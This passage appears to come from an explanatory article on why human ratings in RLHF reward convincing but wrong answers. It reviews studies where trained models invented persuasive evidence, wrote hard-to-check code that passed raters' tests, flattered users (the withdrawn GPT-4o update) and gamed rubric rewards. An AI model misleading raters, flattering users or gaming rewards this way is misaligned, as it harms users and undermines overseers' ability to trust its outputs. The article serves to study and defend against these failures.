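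For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model against a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they studied how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

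The human study used 250 questions per task. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These raters had three minutes per answer and could see the passage on the screen. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The raters had passed a trial round, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which model had written an answer.

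| | Reading: reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading: reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments. Approval rose anyway, and raters accepted many more of the wrong answers.

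With one of the reading rewards, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, worse than chance. This may be partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as disapproval, so an unsure rater was always marked wrong on a correct answer. This scoring can't have raised the false positive rate, because "not sure" counted as the right verdict on a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues compared the two models' false positive rates only on questions that both got wrong, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the increase after training. Their sampling left about 100 such questions per experiment, which gives each rate a margin of error of around ten points. The same starting model had a false positive rate of 41.0% in one reading experiment and 46.7% in the other. The increases after training were 18 to 24 points, which is too large to be this kind of noise.

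Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' comments and the outputs suggest that the starting model often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence when it argued for a wrong answer, whereas the trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on tests. Some of these programs passed every test the rater wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

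The programming result shows that even a hidden test can be an unreliable cue. The model never saw the raters' tests, but those tests resembled the easy ones that training had rewarded and didn't cover the difficult cases.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the true answers and the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the main cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

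### A dispute about the missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading experiments received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

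The model in training also received little of the story, because the code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter in about 98% of its answers. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

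They then repaired the experiment that used Arena votes. They switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave both models the full story and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, or from 36% to 70% according to their appendix, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. The appendix's lower starting figure may partly reflect responses that ran out of space before giving an answer.

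The covariance rule helps explain both results. When the reward model doesn't have access to the story, its scores barely correlate with correctness, so training does little to increase correctness. The reward model can still reward a consistent, well-evidenced argument. When it has access to the story, it can score correct answers higher, and training makes them more common.

But other changes mattered besides restoring the story. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the other changes but removed most of the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, the pattern they call reward hacking. This contradicts their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The missing story can explain why the model failed to learn the right answers, but something else in the original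 set-up must have helped cause the decline in accuracy. The prompts for the repaired version also describe a checker that marks whether quotations match the story, which would give the reward model help that a hurried rater may not have.

Wen's team replied that both choices were deliberate. They said that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts as the largest laboratories do. They withheld the story from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long source. This is a realistic concern, but the raters in their study had the passage in front of them, so a reward model without it imitated them poorly. The paper also presented the training as standard practice without telling readers about either choice.

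Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their critique leaves the question about raters open. A model that is right 72% of the time may still be more convincing when it is wrong. In the 100-answer example, correctness also rose to 72%, but the false positive rate doubled. Showing the repaired model's wrong answers to raters would settle whether something similar happened here.

The critics also reran only one of the three experiments, because a single run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. For the programming experiment, they found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense code that raters find hard to read, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the result. The reward in that experiment also resembled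 what raters did, so it remains the better evidence that training on a weak check can make wrong answers harder to detect.

The original human data still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues agree that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learn from users' feedback.

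### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

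OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reporting that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

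Under the covariance rule, a modest change in weights could do this. When β is small, the effects of different rewards on a trait add together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery has a covariance of −0.02 with the main reward and +0.05 with the thumbs reward. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward 20%, the weighted total is −0.006 and training makes flattery rarer. At 70% and 30%, the total is +0.001 and training makes flattery more common.

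OpenAI's explanation is only an early assessment, and the company published no data that would separate the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the update's other changes, including those to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks. It gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

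Trials with users were a weak safeguard in this case. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will increase flattery, and the more flattering model will score better in a trial that counts the same ratings.

The incident is much better evidence about feedback from users than about paid annotation. A ChatGPT user chooses whether to rate an answer, and the answer is to their own question, often about their own plans or beliefs. Paid raters usually judge other people's prompts, follow written instructions and may have their work checked. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, users' ratings should be more biased towards agreement than paid raters' are. Prolific's participants were paid but judged conversations they had started themselves, and in the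 within-model analysis they rewarded sycophancy only slightly.

Users also have information that paid raters lack. Someone who has run the code or followed the travel directions may know whether the answer worked, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the person who asks about ibuprofen and aspirin is unlikely to notice that the aspirin has become less effective, so their thumbs-up is weak evidence that the answer was right.

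## Making ratings depend less on unreliable cues

A rater with three minutes can't settle the question about ibuprofen, but a pharmacist could. Before buying more ratings or correcting existing ones, people running a rating project should therefore sort claims by who or what can check them.

### Sorting claims by who can check them

Sorting claims is better than sorting whole prompts, because a single answer can contain several kinds of claim. For example, a reply to the aspirin user might add up a daily dose, state that ibuprofen can weaken aspirin's effect, and reassure the user that pharmacists get this question all the time.

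| Who can check it | Example | What to ask raters | What decides correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | A sum, or code with tests | Is the answer clear and usable? | The program's result |
| A rater with time and sources | A well-documented drug interaction | Is this claim accurate, and which passage settles it? | The rater's verdict, with expert spot checks |
| None of the available raters | Whether a rare drug combination suits this patient | Is it clear, and does it address the question? | An expert's checked label, or nothing |

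Automated checks are only as reliable as their tests. In Wen and colleagues' study, programs written by the trained model passed easy tests but failed hard ones. When a person does the checking, the form should offer "could not check" as an answer, and the project should send those claims to someone else instead of recording a tie or a rejection. Paying raters by the item discourages them from looking things up.

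If none of the raters can check a claim, asking them which answer is better encourages them to guess from tone. They can still judge clarity, but a policy trained only on clarity gets no reward for being right. These prompts are therefore best left out of training until someone can supply labels that have been checked.

The subject of a question is a poor predictor of whether raters can check the answer, so it is worth testing this in a pilot. If 100 raters each judge one answer from a set that is half right and half wrong, 60% accuracy is barely distinguishable from guessing.

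In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built an AI fact-checker whose confidence helped decide which sentences people should check. The fact-checker searches the web, and they ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. It matched careful human labels on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those 280 sentences to people gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

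That gain of 1.6 points is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers measured it on the same sentences for which they had chosen one of the best thresholds. The saving in labour is larger, since people had to rate only 15% of the sentences. However, the reported accuracies imply that the fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of the other 1,638, and no person would have seen those errors. A project that uses this method should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

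### Why more raters don't cure a shared error

Suppose nine raters judge an answer independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from nine. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 90% of the time. If a persuasive wrong answer lowers p to 0.4, the majority is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. With 25 raters, it would be right about 15% of the time.

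If half the answers in a batch are persuasive but wrong, a single rater judges 55% of the batch correctly and a panel of nine judges 58% correctly. The project would pay nine times as much for a gain of three percentage points, and accuracy on the persuasive wrong answers would fall from 40% to 27%.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, which had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters, each with a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The most likely explanation for the gap is that some sentences misled most of the people who rated them.

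Adding raters still helps when they tend to make different mistakes. To test whether they do, a project can take answers already verified as wrong and compare the verdicts of one, three and nine raters. If larger panels accept more of these answers, the money is better spent on making each rater more accurate.

### Expert raters

Hiring experts can raise p if the experts are answering the same question. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their scoring.

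The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. It was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2 on this scale. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the more lenient one rated a 4.

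According to the abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In the detailed results, however, replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation, at 0.602 points compared with 0.598 for suicide. Replies about ADHD had the lowest, at 0.461.

The correlations may overstate the disagreement. If all the replies are of similar quality, the intraclass correlation will be low even when raters give similar scores, and here the average deviation was only about half a point. But the dispute over boundaries is too consistent to be an artefact of the statistic.

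Averaging makes scores more stable without settling such a dispute. The reliability of an average of n raters is

n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

where ICC is the intraclass correlation for one rater. For all scales together, this rises from 0.269 with one psychiatrist to 0.525 with three, and would pass 0.75, conventionally excellent, with nine. Yet a reply that gets a 4 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another would still average 3, a score that neither of them thinks is right.

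Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. Part of the disagreement looks easier to resolve. Both psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Whether every reply should say it comes from an AI is a policy decision, and the developer can make it openly instead of letting it depend on which experts are chosen.

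Three psychiatrists are also too few to represent experts in general. In SciArena, researchers judging scientific answers agreed with a second expert 82% of the time. Before treating an expert's verdict as a checked label, a project should have a second expert judge some of the same items independently. If the two experts still disagree about an item after comparing their evidence, neither verdict should count as a checked label.

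### Rubrics and separate questions

Splitting boundaries into two factual questions creates a small rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer. Even with separate questions, raters may not judge each criterion separately. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of potential harm correlated at 0.914, although a harm can be severe but unlikely. A yes-or-no question about something visible in the text leaves less room for a rater's general impression to affect the score.

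Once a rubric becomes a training reward, though, the policy can learn to satisfy its criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with another AI model marking each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models marked the same answers for evaluation only. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how often all three stronger models rejected the credit that an answer had newly earned for a criterion.

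When GPT-4o-mini did the marking, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a more accurate marker, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

The marker's wrong credits were split roughly evenly among answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that only implied what the criterion required, and answers that matched the topic but not the exact claim. Hurried people could easily make the same mistakes, so rubrics for human raters should ask about one fact at a time, and raters should highlight the sentence that meets each criterion.

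The rubrics caused a second problem, which the better marker didn't prevent. When the three stronger models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

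Every judge in this study was an AI model, and these models could have preferred the original answers partly because they were shorter. The 0.85-point drop in factual correctness, on a seven-point scale, is harder to explain that way. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each combination of subject and marker only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

A rating form can reduce the imbalance by following "Does the answer mention drug interactions?" with "Is what it says about them correct?" It should also include an open question about anything false or unnecessary in the answer. Some overall ratings from people who haven't seen the rubric will show whether rubric scores still rise with overall quality.

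### What raters believe about the model

Some ratings depend on what a rater expects the model to do next. For example, an AI agent updating a customer database could change the live records directly or take longer and make a copy first. The faster plan is better if the agent never makes mistakes, but the slower one is safer if it sometimes enters a wrong command. A rater who overestimates the agent may therefore wrongly reward the faster plan.

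Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with simulated driving in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). People compared 15 pairs of videos in which a self-driving car either saved time or drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. The final analysis included 46 people from each group.

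People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, so we can't tell from this experiment which video changed people's preferences. The researchers also excluded many participants who failed attention checks, and counted only choices that people made with extreme confidence.

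In a separate simulation, an agent crossed a grid bordered by cliffs. In most conditions, but not all, training worked better with preferences based on the agent's true rate of random moves than with preferences based on the assumption that it made none. When half of its moves were random, using the true rate gave an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for assuming no random moves. When only 10% were random, assuming none gave better results than using the true rate (3.11 versus 1.47).

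Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals during data collection. Both take little effort and suit tasks in which an agent has to carry out a plan. They need more care with factual answers, because whether a claim about ibuprofen is true doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Telling raters that a model is usually right gives them a new reason to approve its mistakes. A specific warning, such as "this model often gives outdated doses", directs them to something they can check. A trial of such a warning should count both the correct answers it leads raters to reject and the wrong answers it helps them catch.

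### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Developers can also leave the raters' instructions alone and reduce the influence of suspect choices on the reward model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a weight w to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w × (r(A) − r(B)))]

A choice with w close to zero has almost no influence on the scores. To set the weight, an AI judge estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

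w = 1 / [1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))]

The weight falls to one half when D equals θ, and k controls how steeply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

In the ibuprofen example, 73 of 100 raters choose the wrong answer. The correct answer gets the higher score only if each wrong choice has less than 27/73, or about 37%, of the weight of a correct one. Weights of 0.05 for wrong choices and 0.95 for correct ones easily meet this condition. If the judge gives every choice the same D, the wrong answer still gets the higher score.

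Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about textbook biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Their simulated ratings favored the biased answer over the correct one three to one. On the larger of two datasets, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before any of this training, less than 2% of the time after training with equal weights, and 67.6% of the time after training with the variable weights.

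The benefit depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Compared with training with equal weights, the model improved by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four that the judge detected less than 55% of the time. The method also needed some checked labels. On the larger dataset, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct judges whose verdicts were systematically backwards, and they tuned θ and k on questions with known answers.

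Tone is a harder case than these textbook biases. A judge needs the right answer to recognise that a rater has approved a confident falsehood about ibuprofen, and the project could then use the judge's verdict directly. Without the right answer, a judge could only discount every choice of an assertive answer, including the correct ones. The method is more promising for errors visible without specialist knowledge, such as approving an argument that contradicts itself.

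### AI help with checking

An AI system can also help raters check an answer by criticising it, finding evidence or arguing the other side. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), studies from 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes describe flaws that don't exist. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

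Early results on debate depended on the set-up. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors human judges made with a consultant to the consultant obscuring relevant evidence. Debate's advantage was clearest when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, which isn't the case in many rating tasks.

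*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate also helped people judge disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately than consultancy did. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs, so the people most in need of correction gained less.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

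This is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group began below 50%, so people who guessed the second time would also have improved. Judging from the reported percentages, the group probably had about 90 people, which gives the final figure a margin of error of around ten points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. Two other groups judged the same claims before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Accuracy therefore rose in all three debate groups, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

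Carro and colleagues also tested ways to combine verdicts. When they grouped people's answers and took a majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Voting became useful once the debate had raised individual accuracy above 50%. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. AI judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus, mainly because accuracy fell from about 93% to 82% on panels where the researchers had instructed most judges to hold correct beliefs about the topic. Increasing the AI panels from three to seven judges made no significant difference.

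A debate takes time to read, and a rater may need only the evidence. Jain and colleagues compared ten ways to help raters judge sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Search results and quoted evidence improved accuracy without making raters rely too much on the fact-checker. Adding its explanations, verdicts and confidence led them to accept its mistakes. With evidence alone, the combined accuracy of the fact-checker and the raters rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. If the raters handled the same 280 sentences, this implies that the evidence raised their accuracy on those sentences by about 14 points.

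The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience and became better at finding evidence themselves. Help that suggested a verdict began to lower their accuracy. Help that works in a project's first week may therefore no longer work months later.

Looking things up can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one of two experiments, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, some of them with guidance from the same model. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

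The other experiment used questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Some of its 192 participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model, and the others only talked to the model. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. This could happen if it also made people doubt correct answers. At 75% accuracy, a loss of five points on the correct answers cancels a gain of 15 points on the wrong ones. That tradeoff might be acceptable in a project whose main aim is to avoid rewarding falsehoods.

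Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people working with an AI assistant. Much of the benefit it reported could have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. Any trial of AI help should therefore include a comparison with simply accepting the model's answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and as models improve, ordinary raters will know better than the model on fewer questions.

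### The cost of removing a cue that still works

Statistical corrections such as style control, retraining on altered pairs and a penalty for agreement reduce the reward for a feature in general, so nobody has to recognise a mistake in a particular rating. They also discard information if the feature is still a valid cue.

In the example of 100 answers, when a correct answer is paired with a wrong one and only one of them is assertive, the assertive answer is correct in 48 of every 56 pairs, or 86%. If raters choose it 73% of the time and have nothing else to go on, they are relying on tone too little, and removing the effect of tone would leave them guessing. Once the model sounds assertive in 95% of both its correct and its wrong answers, the assertive answer in such a pair is correct only half the time, so removing the effect of tone loses no useful information.

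This suggests correcting only for excess reliance:

excess = log-odds that raters choose the answer with the cue − log-odds that this answer is correct

Before training, the excess is 0.99 − 1.79 = −0.80, so a penalty isn't justified. If raters' habits don't change, the excess rises to 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 after the model changes its tone, and the correction should then remove the whole effect. Estimating the subtracted term requires checked labels for the current model's outputs.

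Leaving a valid cue in the reward is also risky. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for a known feature to an AI judge's score and trained Qwen3-4B on the total, while recording the judge's original score separately. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total kept rising while the original score levelled off or fell.

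The model exploited features soonest when they accompanied good answers. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a particular format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the odds that an answer contained the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones. The corresponding ratios were 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise.

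Six runs is a small sample, and none of the features strongly predicted success. But the pattern fits the covariance rule, since training for good answers also reinforces features that accompany them. So a cue that indicates quality well in the starting model's answers may be among the first to stop doing so when training rewards it.

### An acceptance test for the trained model

Cue validity and the false positive rate can change during training, so a project should measure both again on the new model's outputs before releasing it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini as the marker, it wrongly gave credit more often as training went on. False positive rates in Wen and colleagues' study rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

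The sample must contain enough wrong answers to detect an increase in how often raters accept them. Suppose raters accepted 40% of wrong answers before training, and the trained model gets 28% of questions wrong, as in the reweighted example. The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting increases of various sizes at the usual 5% significance level.

| Increase in the false positive rate | Wrong answers needed from each model | Questions needed |
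|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 97 | about 350 |
| 40% to 55% | 173 | about 620 |
| 40% to 50% | 388 | about 1,390 |

A test that could detect a 20-point increase might run as follows.

1. Choose 350 new questions that raters can't settle in their usual time but experts can. Have the starting model and the trained model answer each one, for a total of 700 answers.
2. Ask experts to check the claims without knowing which model made them or how raters judged them. At ten minutes per answer, this takes about 117 hours.
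3. Have 35 raters judge 20 answers each, under normal working conditions and without seeing two answers to the same question. At three minutes per answer, this takes 35 hours.
4. Calculate the false positive rate for each model, along with the share of correct answers that raters reject. Without the second figure, raters who reject everything would appear to have solved the problem.
5. Compare how often answers with and without each cue are correct. If 93% of the trained model's answers are assertive, only about 25 of its 350 answers will be hedged, so generate more and have experts check another 75 hedged ones. Use these extra answers only for estimating the cue's validity.
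6. Apply limits set before the test. For instance, the project might reject the model if the false positive rate has risen by 13 points or more, roughly the smallest difference that would stand out from chance in this sample, or if correctness has fallen.

Passing this test rules out only a large increase in the false positive rate. If the rate hasn't changed, a project would need about 300 wrong answers from each model, and therefore more than 1,000 questions, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point increase.

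If the model fails, the wrong answers that raters accepted will indicate which claims need different raters, better evidence or no reward from ratings at all. The retrained model needs to be tested on new questions, because a developer who keeps choosing between versions by their results on the same 350 questions will favor versions that do well on those in particular, and the score will gradually stop reflecting how the model does on others.
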